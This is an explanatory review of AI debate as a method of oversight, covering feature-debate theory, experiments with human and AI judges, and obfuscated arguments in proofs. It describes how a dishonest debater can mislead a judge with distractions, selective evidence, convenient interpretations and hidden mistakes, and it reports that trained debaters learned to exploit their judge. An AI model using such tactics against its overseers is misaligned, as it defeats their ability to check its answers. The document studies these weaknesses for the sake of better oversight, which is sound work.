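The 2020 comment's guess that topic limits and mathematical proofs would hinder manipulation is plausible. A narrow subject makes irrelevant appeals easier to recognise. If debaters may discuss only whether a bridge can carry a certain load, an opponent can object to a remark about the judge's career without explaining what it is meant to achieve. The rules could also let a filter remove such remarks before the judge reads them.

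Formal proofs allow a stricter safeguard. A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer program to check every step, so the program can report whether the proof is valid without a person having to read it. This greatly reduces how much a debater can communicate. A message of 50 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 664 bits of information, whereas a report of "valid" or "invalid" carries at most one bit.

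A formal proof gives less protection if people read it, since a debater could put ordinary language in its comments or variable names. The program that checks the proof also has to be secure, because a debater might exploit a fault in it instead of persuading a person. And a formal proof can't settle most everyday questions, such as where to have dinner. Debaters can still keep to the subject on these questions, but a relevant argument can be misleading.

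## Which features of a question let a wrong answer win?

A debater who stays on topic and never lies can still mislead a judge by choosing which facts to mention. How much this matters depends on the question. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) looked for the questions on which every optimal strategy leads to the true answer. The following year, Kovařík sorted questions into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

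In the general model, both debaters know the state of the world and choose their answers at the same time. The judge may check one fact before dividing the reward between them, and the outcome is the answer of the debater who gets the larger share. The debate error is the distance between this outcome and the truth. A debate is truth-promoting if optimal play brings this error to zero. By default, this must hold in every possible world, including very unlikely ones.

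### Feature debate

To get definite results, Kovařík and Carey studied a much simpler game called feature debate. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. A yes/no fact is 1 if true and 0 if false. The answer is also a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of the features. Each argument truthfully reveals the value of one feature, and each debater has N turns, so the judge hears 2N arguments.

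The judge starts with the correct probability for every way the world could be, and updates correctly on each feature. But the judge treats the features as if they had come up by chance, even though the debaters picked them.

A debater's reward is how far its opponent's answer is from the judge's final estimate, minus how far its own answer is. If the judge ends at 0.7, a debater who answered 0.8 scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 against an opponent who answered 0.4. A debater therefore does better by predicting the judge's final estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. Sometimes the final estimate depends on who speaks last, and then every answer between the two possible estimates is equally good for the debaters.

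If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them in its own turns, whatever the opponent does, so the judge ends with the true answer. This can fail when the answer depends on N + 1 features. Kovařík and Carey construct one such question on which the error reaches 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and another on which it averages 1/2 over all worlds. They describe three kinds of question that cause trouble, which they call unfair, unstable and open to distraction.

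### Unfair questions

A question is unfair if one side needs more arguments than the other to make its case. One example is whether a dish with five ingredients is safe for a guest with a nut allergy. It is safe only if all five are free of nuts. They all are, so the true answer is yes.

Suppose that, as far as the judge knows, each of the five ingredients is as likely to contain nuts as not. The judge then starts with a probability of 1/32 that none of them contains nuts. Each debater has three turns. The honest debater uses each turn to show that one ingredient is free of nuts, which raises the probability to 1/16, then 1/8, then 1/4. The opponent has no ingredient with nuts to show, but it can spend its turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the plates. The judge ends at 1/4, although all five ingredients are free of nuts. If the debaters may answer only "yes" (1) or "no" (0),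 "no" wins because 1/4 is closer to 0 than to 1.

The judge would end at 1/2 if each debater had four turns, and at 1 if each had five. Kovařík and Carey also construct a case where being just one turn short produces an error of 1. The features can take any value from 0 to 1, and the answer is "yes" only if every relevant feature is exactly 1. The judge considers an exact 1 practically impossible, so the estimate stays at 0 until the honest debater has shown every relevant feature.

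The dish example goes wrong in only one of the 32 possible combinations of ingredients. In the other 31, the opponent can show an ingredient that contains nuts, and the judge correctly ends at 0, so the average error is about 0.02. The debate would also do better if the judge had more reason to be confident at the start. If each ingredient had a 90% chance of being safe, the judge would end at 0.81 and "yes" would win.

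On this question, debate sometimes rejects a safe dish but never approves a dangerous one, so the worst result is that the guest eats something else. The same bias could be deadly for a patient who meets all five conditions required for a transplant, because debate might wrongly conclude that one isn't met.

In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler finds a similar imbalance in a model of debates that cover several issues. Arguments against an option influence the outcome more than arguments for it. Some arguments that count against both the status quo and a comprehensive reform still settle the debate in favour of the status quo.

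True claims may also be hard to defend for reasons other than length. UK AISI worries that deductive argument may not adequately capture some true claims about AI research, especially claims that depend on a researcher's taste or are about which plan to follow.

### Unstable debates

Imagine a lawsuit that went through five appeals. Each court either upheld or reversed the judgment before it, and the question is whether the original loser won in the end. The answer is "yes" if the number of reversals is odd.

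Suppose the judge thinks each court was equally likely to uphold or reverse. The judge's estimate of how the case ended stays at 1/2 until they know all five rulings, because any missing ruling could go either way. If each debater has four turns, either one can keep the judge from learning all five by talking about something else. The only optimal answer is then 1/2, so the error is 1/2 however the case ended. This failure is fairly harmless if the judge reads 1/2 as "I don't know", but if the rules allow only "yes" or "no", the outcome is a coin toss.

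A judge with stronger expectations can be confidently wrong. Suppose the judge expects each court to reverse a judgment only 1% of the time, but all five courts reversed. The judge initially puts the chance that the original loser won at about 5%. As the debaters reveal the reversals one by one, that estimate moves to 96%, 3%, 98%, 1% and finally 100%, because after each of the first four reversals the judge is almost sure that no more are coming.

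If each debater has only two turns, whoever speaks last can leave the judge nearly certain of either answer by revealing one more reversal or mentioning something irrelevant. A large advantage from speaking last is therefore a warning sign that a wrong answer can win.

If the judge is right about how rare reversals are, five in a row have a one in ten billion chance of happening, and debate's failure in that case is hardly a fault. But if the judge is wrong and reversals are common, these swings will be common too.

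### Distracting evidence

Some objections take much longer to answer than to make. Suppose a house is a good buy, and a debater arguing against it points out a crack in one wall. Such cracks are usually serious, so the judge becomes much less confident that the house is a good buy. This crack is harmless, but to show that, the honest debater needs to establish its age, the state of the foundations and measurements showing that it hasn't grown. If each debater has three turns and can make one point per turn, the opponent can raise three objections like this, and the honest debater can answer only one of them.

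In the mathematical version, Kovařík and Carey take an ordinary question and add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely explanation for it. The answer drops to 0 if the problem exists without the explanation. The problem is so unlikely that it hardly affects the judge's estimate at first. Once the opponent reveals the problem, the estimate falls to 0 and stays there until the honest debater reveals the explanation. Kovařík and Carey can make the honest debater need any number of turns by adding more problems or making each explanation depend on several facts. Speaking last also helps the opponent, since nobody can answer its final objection.

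In these cases, the honest debater knows exactly what is wrong with the objection and lacks only the time to explain it, whereas with an obfuscated argument it couldn't find the flaw.

### Pros and cons

A wrong answer is less likely to win a debate when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, meaning that once you know the answer, learning one piece tells you nothing more about the others. Replies to a questionnaire from people who have never met are close to this. Kovařík and Carey think the pros and cons of buying a car are often close enough too.

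Independent evidence is easiest to add up in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so 50% has log-odds of 0 and higher probabilities have positive ones. Each piece of independent evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the judge has already heard. Evidence that is 20 times as likely if the answer is "yes" as if it is "no" adds about 3.

Both debaters do best by presenting their N strongest arguments. The order makes no difference, so neither gains by speaking last. There is only one optimal answer, but it can still be badly wrong.

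Suppose two AIs debate whether someone will like a restaurant, and the judge starts at 50%. A friend who knows the person's tastes very well recommends it, which adds 3 to the log-odds that they will like it. Ten strangers were mildly disappointed, and each of their reviews subtracts 0.5. Each debater gets two turns. One presents the friend's recommendation and then something irrelevant, because it has no other good argument. The other presents two of the reviews. The judge ends at 3 − 1 = +2, or 88%, but all the evidence together gives 3 − 5 = −2, or 12%.

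| Turns for each debater | Final log-odds | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | 92% |
| 2 | +2 | 88% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | −2 | 12% |

A wrong answer can win when it has a few strong arguments and the right answer has many weak ones. The judge doesn't lean towards the right answer until each debater has at least seven turns. Swapping the order of speakers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the result would stay the same.

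The judge may still be able to tell that the debate has settled little. If each debater presents its strongest arguments first, its remaining arguments can't be stronger than the one it just made. In the restaurant debate, the debater in favour has already run out of relevant arguments, and its opponent's last one lowered the log-odds by 0.5. If the judge knows that there are 11 relevant facts and has heard three, the other eight can lower the log-odds by at most 4. The full evidence must therefore put the log-odds between −2 and +2, which is a probability between 12% and 88%. A judge who didn't know how many facts remained couldn't set a lower limit.

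Kovařík and Carey use similar reasoning to end some debates early. If the losing debater has five turns left and its last argument was worth 0.2, it can add at most 1. The judge can stop listening if that isn't enough to change the winner.

### When later details matter less

Feature debate works well on questions whose answers change less and less as you learn more details. The cost of a holiday may be an example, since knowing whether the flights cost nearer £200 or £800 improves the estimate far more than knowing the price of each coffee.

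To model this, Kovařík and Carey let an argument reveal only part of a feature. Each argument gives one more binary digit of its value, which halves the range the value could lie in. They also assume that the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, the third by at most L/8, and so on. The debate error is then at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where the brackets mean that √N is rounded down to a whole number. If L is 1, the error is at most 1/8 with 15 turns each, 1/64 with 45 turns and 1/1024 with 100 turns.

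This is true even if the answer depends on infinitely many features, which no debate could fully reveal. Either debater can use its turns to narrow the ranges of the features that matter most, and its opponent can't widen them again. These particular weights aren't essential, since other known weights would give their own limits.

It is hard to know that a question is of this kind, because somebody has to be sure in advance that no overlooked detail could overturn the answer. What a holiday will cost, for example, doesn't qualify if a clause in the insurance policy could leave the traveller with an enormous hospital bill.

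### Judges who expect selective evidence

Some of these failures happen because the judge is naive. In the debate about the nut allergy, the opponent would have named an ingredient containing nuts if there had been one. A judge who realized this could conclude from the opponent's irrelevant remarks that the dish was safe. That conclusion would be sound as long as the opponent knew every ingredient and wanted to win.

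In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) treat a debate as a mechanism that an uninformed listener uses to get information from two informed debaters with opposing positions. The listener can then look for rules that make the debaters' choice of arguments informative.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, give the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. The politician knows that 32 of the 40 increases point one way and 8 the other, but not which way the 32 point. Two economists on opposite sides each present four examples, and the politician has time to check that they are real. Counting the examples doesn't show who is right, because both sides can easily find four.

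The economist with 32 examples has more to choose from, and the politician can use a rule that rewards this. For example, the politician could announce in advance a preference for examples from countries with seven letters in their names. This has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to be able to satisfy it. More generally, the politician could publish a random ranking of every possible set of four examples and pick whoever presents the higher-ranked set as the winner. The economist with 32 examples can choose among 35,960 sets and the other among only 70, so the wrong side would win about 0.2% of the time.

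This rule counts each side's examples without accounting for how much each one proves. If the restaurant had only five disappointed reviewers, the evidence would come to 3 − 2.5 = +0.5, in favour of going, but a rule that rewards the side with more examples to choose from would favour staying away. The judge also has to know beforehand which situations are possible and how likely they are. Even then, Heckett and Conitzer prove that finding out whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case.

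### Lies, and judges with ordinary limits

Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters don't lie about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. The judge can check only one feature in each debate, but that is enough to make lying a losing strategy. The assumption is reasonable for the prices on a restaurant's menu, but less so for whether a waiter was rude last week, which nobody can check any more.

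The judge in the model is naive about selection but is otherwise much better than any real judge. It starts with correct probabilities and updates them without error. The failures in feature debate therefore don't come from faulty reasoning about individual facts, and more careful judges wouldn't avoid them. The favourable results are less certain to hold for real judges, because they could depend on the model judge's precision. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying how quickly the results get worse as judges depart from the ideal.

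The debaters are also ideal, in that they know everything about the world and play perfectly. Real debaters asked to choose a restaurant may not know what the person likes. A weaker debater could lose while defending the better answer. A losing debater might also complicate the debate on purpose to make the outcome more random, as people do in Go.

### Claims that an opponent can challenge

The model's most important omission is probably that debaters can't make high-level claims. In the debate about the cat photograph, before revealing any pixels, Alice could say that a patch was an eye. A claim like this commits the debater to many smaller ones, and the opponent can challenge any that are false. Kovařík and Carey consider such commitments critical to debate's success.

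High-level claims would make both the lawsuit and the nut allergy questions easy. In the lawsuit, the honest debater could list who was ahead after each of the five appeals. An opponent who disputed the final result would have to identify an entry that didn't follow from the one before it, and the judge would only have to check that one ruling. For the nut allergy, the honest debater would claim that all five ingredients were safe, and the opponent would have to name one that wasn't.

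Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove a general result of this kind. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other either accepts it or points to a step that is wrong. For a calculation with s elementary logical steps, the judge needs to read about

log₂ s + 3

bits of information. Most of these give the location of the disputed step, and the other three are its result and its two inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. In feature debate, a question that depended on a million facts could need a million turns from each debater.

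The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the wrong step. A real opponent might have to guess, and Li and colleagues show that the form of the question then matters again. Suppose a claim is true only if all 99 of its sub-claims are true, and one of them is false. An opponent who picks at random has a one in 99 chance of finding the false one. Over three rounds of this kind, that chance falls to about one in 970,000, compared with one in 64 in their example of the published papers.

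Li and colleagues prove that a cleverer method of choosing sub-claims would not help much when the opponent and the judge can learn whether a sub-claim is true only by asking for a human judgement on it. To be right at least 90% of the time about the claim with 99 sub-claims, the opponent and the judge would need to ask about at least 80 of them.

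## Do experiments find that debate works better on some kinds of question?

In experiments, debate has helped most clearly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a text that only they can read. The results are mixed when the judge sees everything the debaters see but reasons less well than they do.

Each experiment compares debate with a simpler method, usually consultancy (one AI arguing unopposed) or letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy is easier to beat, because half of the consultants usually have to defend a wrong answer.

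### Reading comprehension with a hidden text

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters know the text, but the judge has not read all of it. This gap stands in for the advantage in knowledge that a more capable AI would have over its judge.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate between humans in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). People who knew the text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make the judges more accurate, although reading selected extracts did. They then tried two-turn debates and again found no significant gain.

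Julian Michael and colleagues did find a gain from debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Human debaters could quote from a text that the human judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. Debate stopped helping when the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% with neither.

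Much of this gain may have come from the quotations rather than the arguments. A program checked each quotation against the text and showed the judge whether it was genuine. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that judges in Khan's experiments seem to have done better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate didn't help, so there is little sign that judges learned much from the rebuttals. Most questions also have no single text that a program could use to check the debaters' claims.

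### Hidden information or weaker reasoning?

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the reading results held for other kinds of question. Two copies of the language model Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, each defending an assigned answer. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models. The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave the judge two possible answers to each one.

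In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. These tasks used QuALITY, yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, and very hard science questions with an expert's explanation. In another five, the judge could see everything the debaters could. These covered general knowledge, school mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, and the same hard science questions without the explanation. The ninth task used college-level questions about images that the debaters and the judge could all see.

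Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all three types of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, without the hidden text, the results were less favourable:

| What the judge lacked | Gemma 7B | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro 1.0 | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text that the debaters could read | No gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Nothing (five tasks without images) | Loss | Gain | No clear difference | Loss |
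| Nothing (questions with images) | — | — | — | No clear difference |

The results for Gemini Pro 1.5 help separate the two explanations. The judge and debaters were the same model, so the debaters were no better at reasoning than the judge. Debate made this judge more accurate when the debaters had a text it couldn't see, and less accurate when they didn't. The gain therefore probably came from the information in the text.

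Debate gave the judges only part of that information. Every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the text itself. These results suggest that people should read the relevant source when they can, rather than rely on a debate about it.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the best judges for testing whether debate can make up for weaker reasoning, because they are weaker than the debaters but, unlike Gemma 7B, probably strong enough to follow the arguments. When no information was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and a gain that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if debate made no difference. The result for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate has little or no advantage over direct answering in this setting. They suspect that language models get much more training in answering questions than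 in judging debates, so training them to judge might help.

Encouragingly, debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was especially clear on tasks with nothing hidden from the judge. But stronger debaters made judges noticeably more accurate only on tasks with a hidden text.

The statistical tests compare types of task, not individual tasks, so they don't show, for example, whether debate works better on school mathematics than on science.

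### Different questions, different mistakes

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, half about logic puzzles and half about common misconceptions.

On the logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 failures came from the judge's own errors in logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge still chose the wrong answer. A better debater might not have helped, because the judge couldn't use the correct criticism it had already heard.

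The misconception questions caused more varied problems. Six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting them to suit its answers. In two other debates, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The honest debater argued badly in another two. The last two failures were a logical error and a dispute that the judge couldn't settle without outside information.

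The researchers looked only at failures, so these 24 cases can't show how common each problem is. They do suggest different remedies. A judge that reasons better might have got most of the logic puzzles right, while many of the misconception questions needed clearer wording.

### When the AI chooses its answer

A real AI adviser would usually defend the answer it thought was right. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by selecting the cases in which a consultant was assigned the answer the model gave when asked directly. For debate, they looked at the debater assigned that answer. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images.

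Judges usually accepted the consultant's answer, right or wrong. An opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers, but also led them to reject some right ones.

Whether debate or consultancy is more accurate overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 88% of the time, debate is more accurate overall only if its gain in accuracy when the AI is wrong is more than about 7.3 times its loss when the AI is right. If the AI is right 71% of the time, the gain must be more than about 2.4 times the loss. In the experiments, consultancy was more accurate on questions with a hidden text. On questions without one, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, but weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy.

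People might still prefer debate where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

### Code and visual puzzles

More recent experiments have tested when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a source of training labels, the verdicts used to teach a system which of its answers to repeat. They measured how accurate the labels were but did not train a system on them.

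A model called the proposer wrote an answer and defended it. A critic of the same strength could agree or disagree, so neither had to defend something it thought was false. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

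| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
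| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

Only the three large gains are statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Debate helped in both pairings on puzzles but in only one of three on code. This doesn't show that puzzles suit debate better, because the models differed too. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results either. Among the code pairings, debate helped the one with a gap of 8.5 points but not the one with almost the same gap, 8.7 points, or the one with a gap of 13.2 points.

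Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairings met two other conditions: the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

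In the successful pairings, the critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail. Judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Irving and colleagues had hoped debate would help in this way.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. For questions like these, one good criticism may be as useful as a full debate and require less computation.

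### People judging scientific claims

The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used human judges and hid no text from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims from ten scientific and technical subjects, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In one debate, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false claim was that it only funded exploratory research and later gave up because such flights weren't viable.

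In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment. The main result comes from 92 of them, who judged a pair of claims, read a debate about it and then judged the pair again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from the right one to the wrong one.

Another 80 people talked to a consultant. Sixteen changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate group. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about nine points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size.

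An accuracy of 57.6% is low for a choice between two answers. People who acted on every verdict would gain on average only if a wrong answer did less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one did good. Accuracy was higher when the researchers combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to the more confident ones. With this method, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards.

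Confident verdicts were also more reliable. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debate with others, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75.

The experiment can't show which subjects suit debate best, because the researchers spread people across all ten subjects and analysed the results together. The main experiment had only about nine people per subject, too few to usefully compare, say, nuclear fusion with black holes.

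No text was hidden from these judges, but they still lacked information. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater told them that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, a decisive fact for anyone who didn't know that supersonic airliners had existed. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, rather than when it has to overturn an existing belief. People may therefore have benefited for the same reason as in the reading experiments, even though these judges had no verified quotations to rely on.

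### How prior beliefs change the baseline

The starting accuracy of 41.3% depends partly on how the researchers chose their sample. They asked people about a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, before asking about the specific claims. They then kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal.

Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the right general belief. It rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the wrong one, but most of them still chose the wrong answer. With the same results in each group, overall accuracy would have risen from 57.5% to 67.6% if 90% of the sample had started with the right general belief, and from 24.2% to 47.0% if only 10% had. Debate would have looked more effective in the second sample, with a gain of 22.8 percentage points rather than 10.1, even though most people in it would still have answered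 wrongly. These calculations are only illustrative, because neither group's improvement was statistically significant by itself.

The researchers gave beliefs to AI judges but not to people. Most of the models already knew many of the answers, which left little room for improvement. In one set of tests, the researchers therefore told half of the AI judges to hold a true general belief and the other half a false one. They told all the judges to rely on this belief and the debate, and to ignore their other knowledge.

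| AI judge | Accuracy without an assigned belief, before and after debate | Accuracy with an assigned belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |

Three of these gains were statistically significant: GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one.

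Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when it had a true belief and 13% of the time when it had a false one, so a starting accuracy near 50% doesn't mean that the judges were guessing. After the debate, these figures were 93% and 8%. The debate seems to have pushed both groups slightly towards what they already believed, but the average doesn't show this. In contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it had a false belief.

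These results may not measure how models revise beliefs. The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments. So although the baselines for people and models are similar, their causes may differ.

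For the smallest models, the order of the arguments sometimes mattered more than their content. Llama-3.1-8B, without an assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42% when it came second. A developer who always put the correct argument first when testing such a judge would greatly overestimate its reliability.

Other work suggests that results from one kind of question may not carry over to another. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that AI judges' accuracy differs between mathematics and other fields. A 2026 research note found little or no gain from using debate to audit research.

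### Known answers and assigned sides

All these experiments use questions with known answers, because the researchers need to count the judges' mistakes. Most also offer two answers, exactly one of them right, and assign a debater to each, so someone always defends the right answer. In the original game, both debaters could choose the same wrong answer.

Elasky and colleagues remove part of this guarantee by letting the critic agree with a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues have one debater argue for the answer the model would choose, but an opponent still has to defend the alternative. Both groups check the judge's verdict against a known answer.

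Most of the experiments also prompt existing models to debate rather than training them to win. Developers had already trained many of these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Debaters trained to win may behave differently. In one study that trained models through debate on mathematical reasoning, accuracy rose but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

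Questions with known answers are hard to find on some of the subjects people feel most strongly about, such as divisive political issues. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* leaves out such questions for this reason. An experiment could measure whether a debate changed people's minds about them, but not whether it made their judgments more accurate. Kenton and colleagues' experiments give a small indication of what might go wrong. Some of their questions were ambiguous, so a debater could win by choosing a convenient interpretation, even though each question had an official right answer.

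## Is debate safe for mathematics?

Mathematics is probably the best subject for debate, because each step of a proof is right or wrong regardless of what conclusion anyone wants. If the debaters can lead the judge to a wrong step, the judge can reject the proof without reading the rest. The 2020 comment that proposed sorting questions gave mathematical proofs as a likely source of safe ones.

Debate works well for proofs that the debaters can write out in full, in steps the judge can check. In a longer argument, a dishonest debater may be able to hide a mistake where nobody can find it.

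### Counting prime numbers

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example of an enormous calculation that debate could settle. A computer can quickly test whether a number is prime, even if it has hundreds of digits, but counting all the primes below that number is far slower. For numbers of up to n binary digits, the best counting method they mention takes about 2^(n/2) steps.

Suppose Alice claims in a debate that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The rules require her to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. So at least one of them is wrong, and Bob challenges it.

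| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, and she loses.

In feature debate, each argument reveals one fact, but here each of Alice's counts commits her to many. Every challenge also halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers below 2^100 (more than a million trillion trillion of them) takes only 100 rounds. The judge only has to check some addition and, at the end, test one number. If Alice gives the right total and can count every smaller range correctly, Bob can't win.

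The same method works for a long computer simulation. Alice states the result at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that the simulation must be deterministic, meaning that each state fixes the next.

### The general theorem

These examples illustrate the theorem that perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE in front of a fast judge. Counting primes takes a long time, but it is in this class because it needs little memory. A computer can test the numbers one at a time and store only the running total.

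The proof uses the standard result that any question in PSPACE can be turned into a game in which two players take turns and a fast program decides who won. The answer is "yes" exactly when the first player can force a win. Two perfect debaters therefore answer the question by playing the game, and the judge only has to run the program.

### Can the judge understand the step?

The judge in the theorem is a program that can always carry out the final check, but a human judge may not be able to. If two AIs disagree about a thousand-page proof with 32 lines on each page, halving the proof 15 times leaves one line, such as "Since the sheaf is coherent and the scheme is affine, the higher cohomology vanishes." A specialist would accept this immediately, but someone who doesn't know the terms can't tell whether it is right.

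The debaters could explain the terms, but each definition depends on others, and explaining one line might take a whole textbook. If the line relies on a theorem, the judge can check part of it without understanding the terms, by comparing the theorem's conditions with what the proof has already established. This works only if every term keeps the same meaning throughout, and a dishonest debater could use the same term in different senses.

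*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a defence against this trick called cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever the debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning.

Cross-examination doesn't give the judge an expert's knowledge, though. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't write an argument for it that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. Experts have concepts that shorten their reasoning. An argument that avoids those concepts can be far longer, which gives a dishonest debater more places to hide a mistake.

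### Flaws that nobody can find

Halving an argument exposes a lie only if the honest debater knows which half contains it. To play the prime-counting game perfectly, Bob needs to know how many primes are in each half of the range. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, counting them would take about 2^500 steps, which no computer could ever perform, so he would have to guess which half to challenge.

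Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters. The dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, in which both sides knew the conclusion was wrong but neither could find the mistake.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors are extremely hard to find. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number isn't prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable.

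The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could reliably tell could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, insisting that some step must be wrong without saying which.

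Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If so, the opponent's failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is right. But they saw no such difference in their physics debates, and they point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

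They also give a method from formal logic for hiding a mistake. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true. It then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

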